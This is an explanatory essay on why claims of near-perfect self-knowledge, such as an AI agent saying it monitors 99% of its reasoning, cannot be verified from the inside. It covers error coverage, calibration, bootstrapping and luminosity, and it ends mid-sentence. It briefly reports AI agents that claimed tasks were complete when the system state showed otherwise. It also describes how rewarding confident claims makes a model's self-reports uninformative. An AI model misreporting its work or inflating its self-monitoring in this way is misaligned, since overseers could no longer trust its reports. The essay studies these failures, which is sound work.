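# Claims of near-perfect self-knowledge: why they cannot be verified, and what can be tested instead

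## What does a claim of near-perfect self-knowledge say?

Self-knowledge is an agent's knowledge of its own states, such as what it thinks, believes, wants or feels. In a wider sense, it also covers how well the agent performs and where it goes wrong. An agent here is any person or program that acts and can report on itself. Agents sometimes put a number on their self-knowledge, as when a person says "I know 99% of myself" or an AI system writes "I monitor 99% of my reasoning". Since Descartes, most philosophers have held that people know their own minds in a different and more secure way than they know the outside world. Psychologists have tested parts of that belief in the laboratory, and since about 2023 a growing number of researchers have put similar questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

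### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call the monitoring and regulating of one's own thinking metacognition. John Flavell, an American developmental psychologist, gave it that name in the 1970s and divided it into knowledge about cognition and control of cognition. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, built a framework on a similar division. They split thinking into an object-level, which does a task such as memorising a list of words, and a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. The meta-level monitors the object-level to update this model, and controls it by starting, continuing or stopping an activity. A student monitors her learning when she judges that she knows a chapter, and controls it when she closes the book.

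A percentage such as "99% of my reasoning" concerns only self-monitoring, the part of metacognition that registers one's own states, decisions and errors. Monitoring can work without control. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. An agent could therefore notice all of its mistakes without correcting any of them.

Researchers now use the same scheme for language models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes metacognition as a loop of monitoring and control. But it adds that researchers in this field have no agreed definition and often use the word for little more than a model revising its own answer.

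### Self-report and ground truth

Researchers cannot observe monitoring directly, so their main evidence is the self-report, a statement that an agent makes about its own states, reasons, abilities or errors. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect measuring devices of their own processes. They compare their approach to that of a specialist in optics, who studies a telescope to find out where it shows things correctly and where it distorts them, whereas early astronomers assumed the view through it was correct.

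Checking a self-report requires ground truth, a record of what happened that does not depend on the agent's report. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, college students could study each item on a list for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall everything. On the test they recalled 49%. The test supplied the ground truth, and without it the experimenters would have had only the students' decision to stop studying. Some AI agents can be checked in a similar way. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) cite agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. They interpret this as a failure of self-monitoring, in which the agents never checked their claims against the actual state of the system.

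### What "99% of myself" leaves open

A percentage is a share of some total, but "myself" does not specify a total. A person has sensations, moods, beliefs, wishes, motives and abilities, and nobody has a complete list of them against which to check a figure like 99 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) points out that even the main philosophical theories cover different sets of states. Some explain how people know their present experiences, others only how they know their beliefs and intentions. A woman might judge her itches very accurately but her motives poorly. For a program, the total depends on whether one counts decisions, lines of written reasoning or single arithmetic operations.

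The period and the tasks matter as much. Someone who has just read a word may conclude that she has learned it because it is still in her short-term memory. Nelson and Narens note that such a judgement tends to predict recall a moment later but can fail to predict recall in an examination. They also distinguish judgements of how hard something will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows an answer one can't currently recall. These judgements do not correlate highly with one another, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the others. For language models, van Duijn and colleagues report that the quality of confidence judgements varies across tasks, subject areas and models. Measuring how well an agent judged its own arithmetic last month therefore doesn't establish how well it will judge its legal advice next month.

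The claim also depends on what counts as knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate, whose therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, but he is mistaken, and she trusts her mother. Had he been right, Kate would have held a true belief about herself because someone else told her, and it is debatable whether that should count as "knowing oneself". Some philosophers ask for less than belief. They argue that, for certain states, anyone in the state has justification for believing that she is in it, even if she never forms the belief. Usage in AI research is just as loose. Among the definitions that Liu and colleagues collect, one concerns a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations, and another concerns its internal belief that it knows a claim, even if the claim is false. A log is weaker than any of these, because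 a program that writes every decision to a file may never have assessed those decisions.

### Missing things and adding things

Kate makes two mistakes. She attributes to herself a distrust she does not have, and she fails to recognise the trust she does have. Philosophers call an agent infallible about its mental states if it cannot be wrong when it thinks it is in one, and omniscient about them if being in one guarantees that it knows it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers today claim either for all mental states. Nelson and Narens note that people's reports of their own monitoring may contain both kinds of error, leaving out things that are there and adding things that are not.

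Both faults can be measured. Coverage is the share of relevant events in an agent, such as its errors, that the agent notices. Report accuracy is the share of the agent's self-reports that are true. An omniscient agent would have 100% coverage, and an infallible one would have 100% report accuracy. Although a claim of "99% self-knowledge" suggests that both are high, one can be near 100% while the other is near zero, as an invented example shows.

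An agent makes 10,000 decisions, logs 9,900 of them, and flags 100 as probable errors. An auditor then checks all 10,000 against outside records, including the 100 unlogged decisions, and finds 400 errors. This example assumes the audit is perfect; real auditors also overlook errors and have to estimate how many. Of the 100 flagged decisions, 80 were errors. A flagged error is a hit, an unflagged error is a miss, and a flag on a sound decision is a false alarm.

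| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 (hits) | 20 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | 320 (misses) | 9,580 (correct rejections) | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The 9,900 unflagged decisions and the 9,900 logged ones are different sets that happen to be the same size. The agent could use these counts to quote any of the following as its degree of self-knowledge.

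| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions recorded | 9,900 ÷ 10,000 | 99% |
| Share of decisions judged correctly | (80 + 9,580) ÷ 10,000 | 96.6% |
| Report accuracy | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Coverage of errors | 80 ÷ 400 | 20% |

The 96.6% figure counts every unflagged decision as one the agent judged to be sound. Report accuracy covers only the flagged decisions, since the agent made no statement about the rest. An agent with this record could truthfully say that it had recorded 99% of its decisions, even though it missed four out of five of its errors. Even the 99% is less reassuring than it looks, because if the 100 decisions missing from the log were all errors, the log would lack a quarter of the errors.

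Coverage and report accuracy also trade off against each other. The agent could reach a report accuracy of 100% by flagging only the decision it is surest was wrong, but its coverage would then be 0.25%. If it flagged all 10,000 decisions, it would cover every error, but only 4% of its flags would be right. Anyone who quotes one figure should therefore quote the other.

### Why the percentage of correct judgements misleads

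The 96.6% is the least informative of the four quantities, although it looks most like an overall score for self-knowledge. An agent that flags nothing is right about all 9,600 sound decisions, so it scores 96% without any self-monitoring. The flags raise the score by 0.6 percentage points.

Meteorologists met this problem in the nineteenth century. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the spring of 1884. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 100 predicted a tornado, and 28 of those were correct. The other 2,703 predicted no tornado, and 2,680 of those were correct. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, which happens to match the agent's figure. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert said the fallacy was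 to treat predicting a tornado and predicting none as equally difficult when tornadoes were very rare.

Gilbert's reply holds because speaking up raises the percentage of correct judgements only when hits outnumber false alarms. A forecaster who speaks up gets the correct rejections and the hits, while one who is always silent gets the same correct rejections and the cases that would have been false alarms. The agent has 80 hits and 20 false alarms, so speaking up raises its percentage a little. Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so speaking up lowered his. His forecasts were still useful, since he caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, and a district under one of his warnings was about fifteen times as likely to see a tornado as a district on an average occasion. An agent that notices little can therefore have a high percentage of correct judgements, and a useful forecaster can score below a useless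 one.

The logician C. S. Peirce offered a better measure later in 1884. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley raised a false alarm. Peirce read the result as the fraction of forecasts that would have to come from an infallible method, with the rest guessed, to produce the same table in the long run. Murphy gives Finley's result as 0.523. The agent's is 80 ÷ 400 minus 20 ÷ 9,600, or 0.198, while an agent that flags nothing scores zero. It is as if the agent knew for certain whether a decision was wrong about a fifth of the time and guessed the rest of the time.

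### Confidence

So far the agent has only flagged decisions or left them alone. Many agents also state how confident they are, and a figure of 99% may be a statement of that kind, as when a coding agent predicts near-certain success on every task. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish two measures of stated confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so a well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Discrimination, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is the degree to which the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

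Good calibration and good discrimination do not imply each other. The agent in the example was right in 96% of its 10,000 decisions. If it had given every decision a confidence of 96%, its calibration would be perfect, but it would have no discrimination, because nobody could use the confidence to tell its 400 errors from its sound decisions. If it had instead given 99% to every sound decision and 98% to every error, an auditor who noticed the pattern could pick out all 400 errors. Yet a confidence of 98% in decisions that are always wrong is almost as badly calibrated as possible. An agent may be well calibrated merely because it knows its average accuracy, which is real but limited self-knowledge.

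### False, unverifiable or too wide

If the agent claims to notice 99% of its errors, the audit's figure of 80 out of 400 shows that the claim is false. The claim "I monitor 99% of my reasoning" is harder to test. It may be true, but to show that, an auditor would need a complete record of the reasoning from a source other than the agent, and a rule for what counts as monitoring a piece of reasoning. Without both, the claim is at best true but unverifiable. It is also hard to refute. A single mistake like Kate's refutes a claim to complete self-knowledge, but a claim of 99% allows for one miss in every hundred, so a critic has to establish both the number of misses and the size of the total.

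Some claims become verifiable only when the agent narrows them. For example, the claim "I flagged 80 of the 400 errors that the audit found in these 10,000 decisions" specifies the events, the period and what counts as noticing, so anyone with the audit and the list of flags can check it. But it is much smaller than the claim about reasoning as a whole, and confirming it would not support the wider figure of 99%.

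## Why can an agent not check such a percentage from the inside?

### The missing denominator

The auditor in the example could calculate the agent's coverage because the audit supplied both the number of errors the agent noticed (80) and the number it made (400). The agent has only the first number. To get the second, it would need a list of the errors it missed, but it can't list an error it hasn't noticed.

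Suppose the agent goes back over its 100 flags and correctly withdraws the 20 false alarms. The only errors it knows of are the 80 it flagged, so it estimates its coverage as 80 ÷ 80, or 100%. It would get the same estimate whether it had made 80, 400 or 4,000 errors, although its true coverage would be 100%, 20% or 2% respectively.

An agent that knows of 80 errors can truthfully claim 99% coverage only if it missed none, because a single missed error would lower coverage to 80 ÷ 81, or 98.8%. Its list of 80 is no evidence that it missed none.

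The agent can search its unflagged decisions again. If it finds 40 more errors, its first search caught at most 80 of 120, or two-thirds, and the claim of 99% is false. If it finds none, the claim is still unconfirmed, because the second search may have missed errors too.

The agent has a complete list of its flags, but to check its report accuracy, it still has to decide which of them were right. If it relies on the same judgement that raised them, it will mostly agree with itself.

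### Bootstrapping

Philosophers discuss this difficulty through the case of a fuel gauge, which Jonathan Vogel introduced in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver named Roxanne has a gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out her reasoning roughly as follows:

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "F".
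2. She trusts the gauge, so she believes that the tank is full.
3. She combines the two beliefs and concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion.
4. She does the same on many other days, with other readings.
5. From an unbroken run of correct readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes a version in which Roxanne cannot see into her tank or remember when she last filled it. After ten days, she credits her fuel gauge with a flawless record, but she has checked its readings only against themselves, so a gauge stuck at "F" would have earned the same record.

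An agent bootstraps when it reasons "I judged this decision to be sound, it is sound, so my judgement was right". In the example, it would count all 10,000 of its judgements as correct, while the auditor counted 9,660. Even an ideal reasoner would be confident of its own record, because the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated.

Vogel used the case to argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, so on this view she is justified at step 2, and it is hard to see where she loses that justification afterwards. The problem doesn't depend on generalizing from many readings, because Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, gives a version without that step. Suppose Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she accepts a single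 reading as true, that "proves" the gauge is always right.

The problem extends beyond reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that it affects every theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable, because such theories make knowledge of reliability too easy to get. His point applies to the senses as well as to gauges. Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, illustrates it with a person who looks at a series of coloured cards. The first card looks red to him, so he believes that it is red, and he notes that the card is the colour it looks. After enough cards he concludes that his colour vision is reliable, without having tested it independently.

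### Checks that cannot fail

Most people sense that Roxanne has done something wrong but find it harder to say what. Titelbaum's answer starts from the old idea in the theory of knowledge that an inquiry which could not have counted against a conclusion cannot count in its favour. He calls an inquiry "no-lose" if, beforehand, the inquirer has no justification for the conclusion but knows that the inquiry will not justify the opposite conclusion, and that it will justify the original one if that is true. He argues that a correct theory of justification would not allow such inquiries, except in a few special cases such as those involving memory loss.

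He illustrates the idea with a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests. If the rumour is true, the jester must tell true stories, and if it is false, he must invent convincing ones. The king hears an evening of stories, all of which happen to be true. It would be absurd to say that the king now has good reason to believe the rumour, because he would have heard similar stories either way.

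An agent that marks its own judgements by its own judgement is in the king's position. Some self-checks can still reveal an error, though. An accountant who adds a column from top to bottom and then from bottom to top may get two different totals, and she then knows that at least one is wrong. Whether such a check can reveal an error depends on the kind of error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a suggestion by Alvin Goldman that random errors in vision would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs, which the person would notice. Systematic errors in vision would not be revealed in this way. Similarly, the accountant will probably catch a slip in carrying a digit, but if she misreads the same entry in the same way both times, her totals will agree.

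Titelbaum tentatively connects this to what makes a check independent. Comparing the gauge with a dipstick is an independent check, and he suggests that this may be partly because the person making it would have access to a bad result. With a missed error, the agent has no sign that anything is wrong, and can't take the absence of a sign as bad news, because a sound decision gives no sign either.

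### How much circular support is worth

Some philosophers nevertheless defend a limited use of circular arguments. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) distinguishes two kinds. An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is among its premises. It is epistemically circular if the conclusion is not among the premises, but nobody could be entitled to the premises without relying on the conclusion in practice. His main example is a track-record argument for sense perception, which lists many perceptual beliefs, reports that each was true, and concludes that perception is reliable. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the window, I can check by looking, but then I am trusting perception too. Asking another person to look "hardly changes the logic of the situation", and using a photograph also relies on perception, because somebody has to look at it.

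Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to draw on that source. He finds it plausible that introspection, memory and reasoning are basic, as well as perception. A fuel gauge is not basic, because its readings can be checked with a dipstick. Other people can likewise check an agent's arithmetic or bookkeeping for errors without consulting the agent. But a percentage for "all of myself" also covers the agent's passing moods and sensations, and its introspection of those may be closer to a basic source.

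Alston then argues that a circular argument can still justify a belief. If a person had to establish that perception is reliable before trusting any perception, she would also have to establish whatever she relied on to show this, and so on without end. At some point it must be enough that her belief was formed in the right way. If that is enough for the argument's premises, she can reason from them to the reliability of perception, and her conclusion may be justified.

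Alston concedes that the argument cannot rationally persuade anyone who truly doubts the conclusion, since that person will also doubt the premises. He also concedes that it fails to provide what he calls "full reflective assurance". Someone who insists on defending every premise soon has to use the reliability of the source as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular. In a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he adds that the same defence is open to crystal-ball gazing. If crystal balls are reliable, their record can show it. A circular record therefore doesn't help people work out which sources deserve trust.

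In a 2003 paper, Van Cleve argued that allowing some circular support is the only way to avoid the conclusion that nobody knows anything through perception. That conclusion follows if two claims are both true. The first is that a perceptual belief is justified only if we already have justification for thinking perception reliable. The second is that we can have that justification only if we already have justified perceptual beliefs.

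Cohen later proposed another solution to the bootstrapping problem. Without looking at a card, I suppose that it looks red, infer within that supposition that it is red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. I would then have a reason to trust my colour vision before using it. Van Cleve replies that the experience of a card looking red justifies me in believing that it is red, and I don't have that experience when I merely suppose that it looks red. But he admits that without this proposal, the problem "is still with us".

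These defences do little for a claim of 99%. At best they show that an agent whose self-monitoring is reliable may be justified in believing that it is, which leaves open the original question of whether it is reliable. They are weaker still once the agent has a reason to doubt its self-monitoring. Michael Bergmann, who also defends some circular support, accepts that a person who doubts her colour vision cannot restore her trust in it by relying on the colour beliefs she doubts. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which students stopped studying too early. A student who has read about it is in a similar position with her own sense of having learned something.

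### What the claim is worth to a listener

A listener need not settle the dispute about justification. She can ask how much the agent's statement should change her mind, and Bayes' rule answers that. Let T be the hypothesis that the agent really does have 99% coverage, and C the event that it claims to. Then

P(T | C) = P(C | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(C | T) × P(T) + P(C | not T) × P(not T)]

P(T) is the listener's probability that the claim is true before she hears it, and P(T | C) is her probability afterward. The change depends on the likelihood ratio, P(C | T) ÷ P(C | not T), which compares how likely the claim is to be made if it is true with how likely it is to be made if it is false.

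Suppose the listener initially gives the claim a 5% chance of being true, and the agent would say "99%" with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim is true. The ratio of the two probabilities is one, so she stays at 5%. If the agent would say "99%" with probability 0.6 when the claim is false, her estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95), or 0.045 ÷ 0.615, which is about 7.3%. The next table keeps the 0.9 and varies the other probability.

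| Probability of the claim if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 13.6% |
| 0.09 | 10 | 34.5% |
| 0.047 | about 19 | about 50% |

The claim can raise the listener's confidence from 5% to even 50% only if an agent without such coverage would make it less than one time in twenty. That is unlikely, because an agent that knows nothing of its misses lacks the denominator for the percentage and may sincerely say "99%" whether or not it is true. The claim can even be more likely to be made when it is false than when it is true. If careful agents tend to doubt themselves and careless ones do not, the claim might have a probability of 0.6 when true and 0.9 when false, and hearing it should lower the listener's confidence from 5% to about 3.4%.

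Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, made the same point when he said it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Barnett's version is set on an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer every question incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor named Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight. Knights and knaves both say yes, so the answer doesn't help Raymond tell them apart. If he began by thinking the three types equally likely, a "yes" raises the probability that the islander is a knight from 33% to 40%, but only because half of the fools would have said no.

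Barnett defends a qualified version of the view that the problem does not come from what the question is about. Raymond would have no better reason to trust this islander's answer if the question were about the weather. By the same reasoning, a listener who has good independent reasons to trust an agent's reports may give some weight to what it says about itself, provided those reasons cover reports of that kind.

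Repeating a claim adds little evidence, because an agent disposed to say "99%" on Monday will probably say it on Tuesday for the same reason. A listener who heard the claim ten times and multiplied her odds by 1.5 each time would go from 5% to about 75%, but that would be correct only if each statement were a separate piece of evidence. An agent's failure to make the claim can be more informative. If an agent would say "99%" with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, not saying it lowers the listener's estimate from 5% to 1.3%.

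Rewards for confidence push the ratio towards one. A job candidate, or a language model in training, may receive approval for sounding sure of itself from people who cannot check whether it is right, so true and false claims are rewarded alike. If the agent at first makes the claim with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, and each round of approval closes half of the remaining gap to 1, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.65 after one round and 0.975 and 0.825 after two. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5 and then to about 1.2, because the probability of making a false claim had more room to rise. A claim that once raised a 5% probability to 13.6% now raises it to 5.9%. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. If the people giving approval could check the claims and penalised the false ones, the ratio would rise instead.

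### A second monitor inside the same agent

The agent could use a second monitor to look for errors the first one missed. How much this helps depends on whether the two monitors miss the same errors.

Suppose the agent with 400 errors, whose first monitor finds 80 of them, adds a second monitor that also finds 80. If the two work independently, the second finds 20% of the errors the first caught and 20% of those it missed. They then have 16 errors in common and find 144 in total, a coverage of 36%. Reaching 99% would take 21 independent monitors of this quality in total.

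Now suppose that 240 of the 400 errors are of a kind neither monitor can detect. Each monitor finds 80 of the other 160, and if they work independently within that group, they find 40 in common and 120 altogether. In the extreme case, the second monitor is a copy of the first and finds the same 80. The agent might try to measure its first monitor by counting how many of the second monitor's finds the first also caught.

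| Relation between the monitors | Found by both | Apparent coverage of the first monitor | Its true coverage | True coverage of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 of 80 | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Shared blind spot of 240 errors | 40 of 80 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Copy | 80 of 80 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

When the two monitors have more in common, the first one looks better but the pair catches fewer errors. If every monitor missed the same 240 errors, the agent could not catch more than 40% of its errors, even with a thousand monitors. If the monitors were all copies of one another, the agent would still catch only 20%, yet every comparison between them would give a perfect result.

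Two monitors inside one agent can share a blind spot in many ways. They may work from the same records. If both read only the log, neither can find an error among the 100 decisions that the agent never logged. They may also rely on the same beliefs. A writer who types "teh" in a hurry will probably catch it on a second reading, but if she believes that "accommodate" has one "m", she will miss the misspelling every time. She may also be slower to suspect herself of error than to suspect other people, a tendency that psychologists call the bias blind spot when the error is bias.

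A third monitor added to check the second would need checking too. Titelbaum describes a hypothetical dashboard light that signals that all the dashboard lights are working. If that light is faulty and always on, it gives the same signal as a working one.

The agent cannot tell from the overlap alone which row of the table describes it. Suppose two monitors each find 80 errors, with 40 in common. This is the expected result both for independent monitors in an agent that made 160 errors and for monitors with a shared blind spot in an agent that made 400. Capture-recapture, a statistical method that estimates a total from such overlaps, needs an assumption about independence for the same reason. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowledge of errors that neither monitor found. A second monitor that reads the bank's statements instead of the agent's own log could find payments missing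 from the log, but the check would then be partly external.

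## Could an ideal reasoner know itself perfectly?

The agent with 400 errors overlooks most of them, and its monitors may share a blind spot. An ideal reasoner would have neither fault, and it would never forget anything or make a logical error. If it could know itself perfectly, the only problem with a claim of 99% would be verifying it; otherwise, part of the problem would be a limit on self-knowledge itself.

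### A forecaster who has to trust himself

Statisticians often model an ideal reasoner as coherent, meaning that its probabilities obey the laws of probability. A coherent reasoner never considers a combination of bets fair if it is certain to lose money. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid asked what such a reasoner must think of its own forecasts. Each day, Dawid's forecaster states the probability of rain tomorrow, then learns the outcome before making the next forecast.

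Someone then picks out some of the days as a test. She may use any rule that relies only on information available when the forecast was made. (If she could look at the outcomes, she could pick only dry days.) Among the days picked up to day k, let pₖ be the share on which it rained and πₖ the average probability that the forecaster gave to rain. Dawid proved that, if the test set never stops growing, a coherent forecaster must give probability one to

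pₖ − πₖ → 0

If she picks the days on which he said about 30%, he must be certain that in the long run it will rain on about 30% of them, which means he must be certain that he is well calibrated. If a wet day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, then by his own probabilities the expected difference between the outcome and the forecast is zero every day, whatever happened before. The differences therefore behave like winnings in a fair game, and their average tends to zero.

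He must be certain of this however badly he does. Suppose he also names a median each day for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, a value he thinks the temperature is as likely as not to exceed. He must then treat the results as tosses of a fair coin. At the outset, he thinks there is less than a one in a billion chance that 80 or more of the next 100 temperatures will exceed his medians. If that happens, he must still give the next temperature a one in two chance of exceeding its median, because that is what naming a median means. Dawid concludes that he must "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated". He can't use his record to correct his forecasts either, because he already took it into account when he made them.

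In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent but will probably be wrong within days. Coherent forecasters are equally certain of their long-run calibration whether they are good or bad, so a listener learns nothing from that certainty.

Dawid saw a paradox here, since no realistic forecaster would trust himself that far. He favored a form of "Cromwell's rule", under which nobody should give probability zero to something that could happen, and miscalibration certainly can. He thought a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as those of a medical diagnosis program, and revise or replace them when they fail. But a forecaster who does this is incoherent and has no guarantee of doing better. The only way to avoid this problem would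 be to have a coherent set of probabilities that already allowed for its own calibration record. Dawid doubted that such a set could exist, and Oakes (1985) showed that none does.

Kadane was less worried, because the certainty concerns the infinitely distant future, and no finite run of forecasts can contradict a claim about a limit. He also pointed out that nobody could write down the probabilities Dawid's theorem requires, because they would have to anticipate every future observation and discovery. Kadane is right that a coherent forecaster need not be certain about his first hundred forecasts, but with the medians the forecaster has to be very nearly certain.

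### Must an ideal reasoner be this confident?

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) turned Dawid's worry into an objection to Bayesianism, the view that a rational agent has coherent probabilities and updates them on evidence by the rules of probability. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) In one of his examples, an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is periodic. Any finite beginning fits both answers. The agent meets Belot's low standard for success if, from some point on, it always gives "periodic" a probability of at least one half when the sequence is periodic, and less than one half when it is not.

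An agent is open-minded in Belot's sense if, at every point, some further digits would raise its probability to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. An opponent can therefore keep the agent from ever settling by alternating between digits that raise the probability and digits that lower it. Every Bayesian agent fails on infinitely many sequences. An open-minded agent must give probability zero to failing, even though it fails on "typical" sequences, meaning that the sequences on which it succeeds form a set that topologists class as negligibly small.

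The same trick works against Dawid's forecaster. Suppose it snows on exactly those days for which he gave snow a probability below 50%. His forecasts are then off by at least 50 percentage points every day, yet he remains certain that they will match the frequencies in the end. Belot objects that Bayesian agents are not allowed to think they might fail at such tasks. He doesn't blame them for failing, since every other method fails too.

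Critics have questioned the word "typical". When a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads tends to one half with probability one, yet the set of sequences in which this happens is negligibly small in the topological sense. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, call the topological conditions they find behind Belot's criticism self-defeating, because an agent who met them would need extreme opinions about such frequencies. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that this misreads Belot, who wants rational agents to be permitted, not required, to doubt themselves on typical sequences.

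They prefer a reply that Adam Elga gave in 2016. Belot's theorem relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Bruno de Finetti had rejected this rule because it excludes a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. If each ticket has the same positive chance of winning, the chances add up to infinity, and if each has a chance of zero, they add up to zero instead of one. Elga showed that an agent who applies the addition rule only to finite lists can coherently give a positive probability to failing on typical sequences.

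This reply shows that an ideal reasoner need not be certain of its eventual success. But it doesn't exempt the forecaster in Denver, because as long as his thermometer has finitely many readings, the figure of less than one in a billion follows from finite addition alone.

### Knowing that one feels cold

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that there are limits to what people can know even about their present feelings, which seem much easier to know than the future events that forecasters predict. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to know that she is. Johnson (2021) notes in *Disjunctive Luminosity* that the main candidates are feelings such as pain or coldness.

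Williamson imagines a person who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to how cold she feels, so if she is in a position to know that she feels cold, she does know it. She notices no change from one millisecond to the next. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out his argument with four premises:

1. Luminosity: if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
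2. Margin for error: if she knows at a given moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold one millisecond later.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

She feels cold at dawn (third premise), so she knows that she feels cold (first premise), so she still feels cold a millisecond later (second premise). If dawn is at six, repeating this step 21.6 million times implies that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fourth premise. The last two premises only describe the example, so we must reject either luminosity or the margin for error.

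Williamson keeps the margin for error because he thinks that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Srinivasan illustrates this with a person who looks out of the window and correctly believes it is raining, although she is seeing a video of rain that a prankster has put on a screen. She doesn't know it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had stopped. The person in Williamson's story is in a similar position at the last moment she feels cold. Her belief that she is cold is true, but a millisecond later she could hold it on almost the same basis and be wrong.

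Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, replies that Williamson assumes what defenders of luminosity deny, that a feeling and the belief about it can diverge widely even under ideal reflection. Someone who is warming up might stop believing that she feels cold at the very moment she stops feeling cold, in which case she never holds a false belief. Williamson cannot simply add that if she believes it at one moment, she also believes it at the next, because she would then still believe it at noon, when she no longer feels cold. Berker also considers the possibility that someone who has reflected fully necessarily feels cold if and only if she believes that she does.

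Srinivasan needs only a weaker assumption, that the person could easily have gone on believing that she feels cold. People are disposed to believe the same thing in very similar situations. Someone who believes that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles will tend to believe the same of a jar of 999. If a person stops believing that she feels cold just when she stops feeling cold, she is lucky. Berker objects that this assumption, applied repeatedly, would allow a person to feel extremely hot while believing that she feels cold. Srinivasan accepts that this is possible, for instance after long psychological priming, but thinks such cases are too remote to affect what people normally know.

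Srinivasan uses degrees of confidence to answer the view that feeling and belief necessarily go together. At the last moment the person feels cold, she is just confident enough to count as believing that she does. A millisecond later she is nearly as confident, but she no longer feels cold. If knowledge requires that she could not easily have been almost as confident of something untrue, then at the earlier moment she did not know that she felt cold. A defender of luminosity can still reject that requirement or deny that the two moments are similar enough, but Srinivasan thinks these replies have serious drawbacks.

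Even if Williamson is right, the gap in self-knowledge may be small. Suppose the person feels cold for three hours and fails to know it only during the last minute. She knows that she feels cold during the other 179 minutes, or 99.4% of the time. But the argument applies to knowing as well as to feeling cold. Shortly before that last minute, she knows that she feels cold without being in a position to know that she knows it.

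Srinivasan's defence also rests on an empirical assumption about creatures like us, so it would not apply to a reasoner whose states changed in sharp steps and whose beliefs followed every step. Showing that even this reasoner cannot know itself perfectly requires a different argument.

### A sentence about its own probability

Consider the sentence "This agent gives this sentence a probability below one half." Suppose the agent is coherent and knows its own probabilities exactly. Then, for every sentence, it is certain and correct about whether it gives that sentence a probability below one half.

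If the agent gives the sentence a probability below one half, it is certain that it does. The sentence is true exactly when it does, so the agent must give it a probability of one, which is a contradiction. If the agent gives the sentence one half or more, it is certain that the sentence is false and must give it a probability of zero, which is also a contradiction. The agent could decline to give the sentence any probability, but the sentence would then be false, and the agent would have no opinion on a simple fact about itself.

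Logicians can use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to construct such a self-referential sentence, without the word "this", in any language that contains basic arithmetic and a symbol for the agent's probabilities. Banning the word would therefore not avoid the problem, and neither would giving the agent more memory or computing time.

### Self-knowledge to any number of decimal places

Exact self-knowledge is impossible for such an agent, but knowledge that falls only slightly short of it is not. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, proposed a weaker requirement, which they call a reflection principle. Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent gives to a sentence φ, and let a and b be any two fractions. Then

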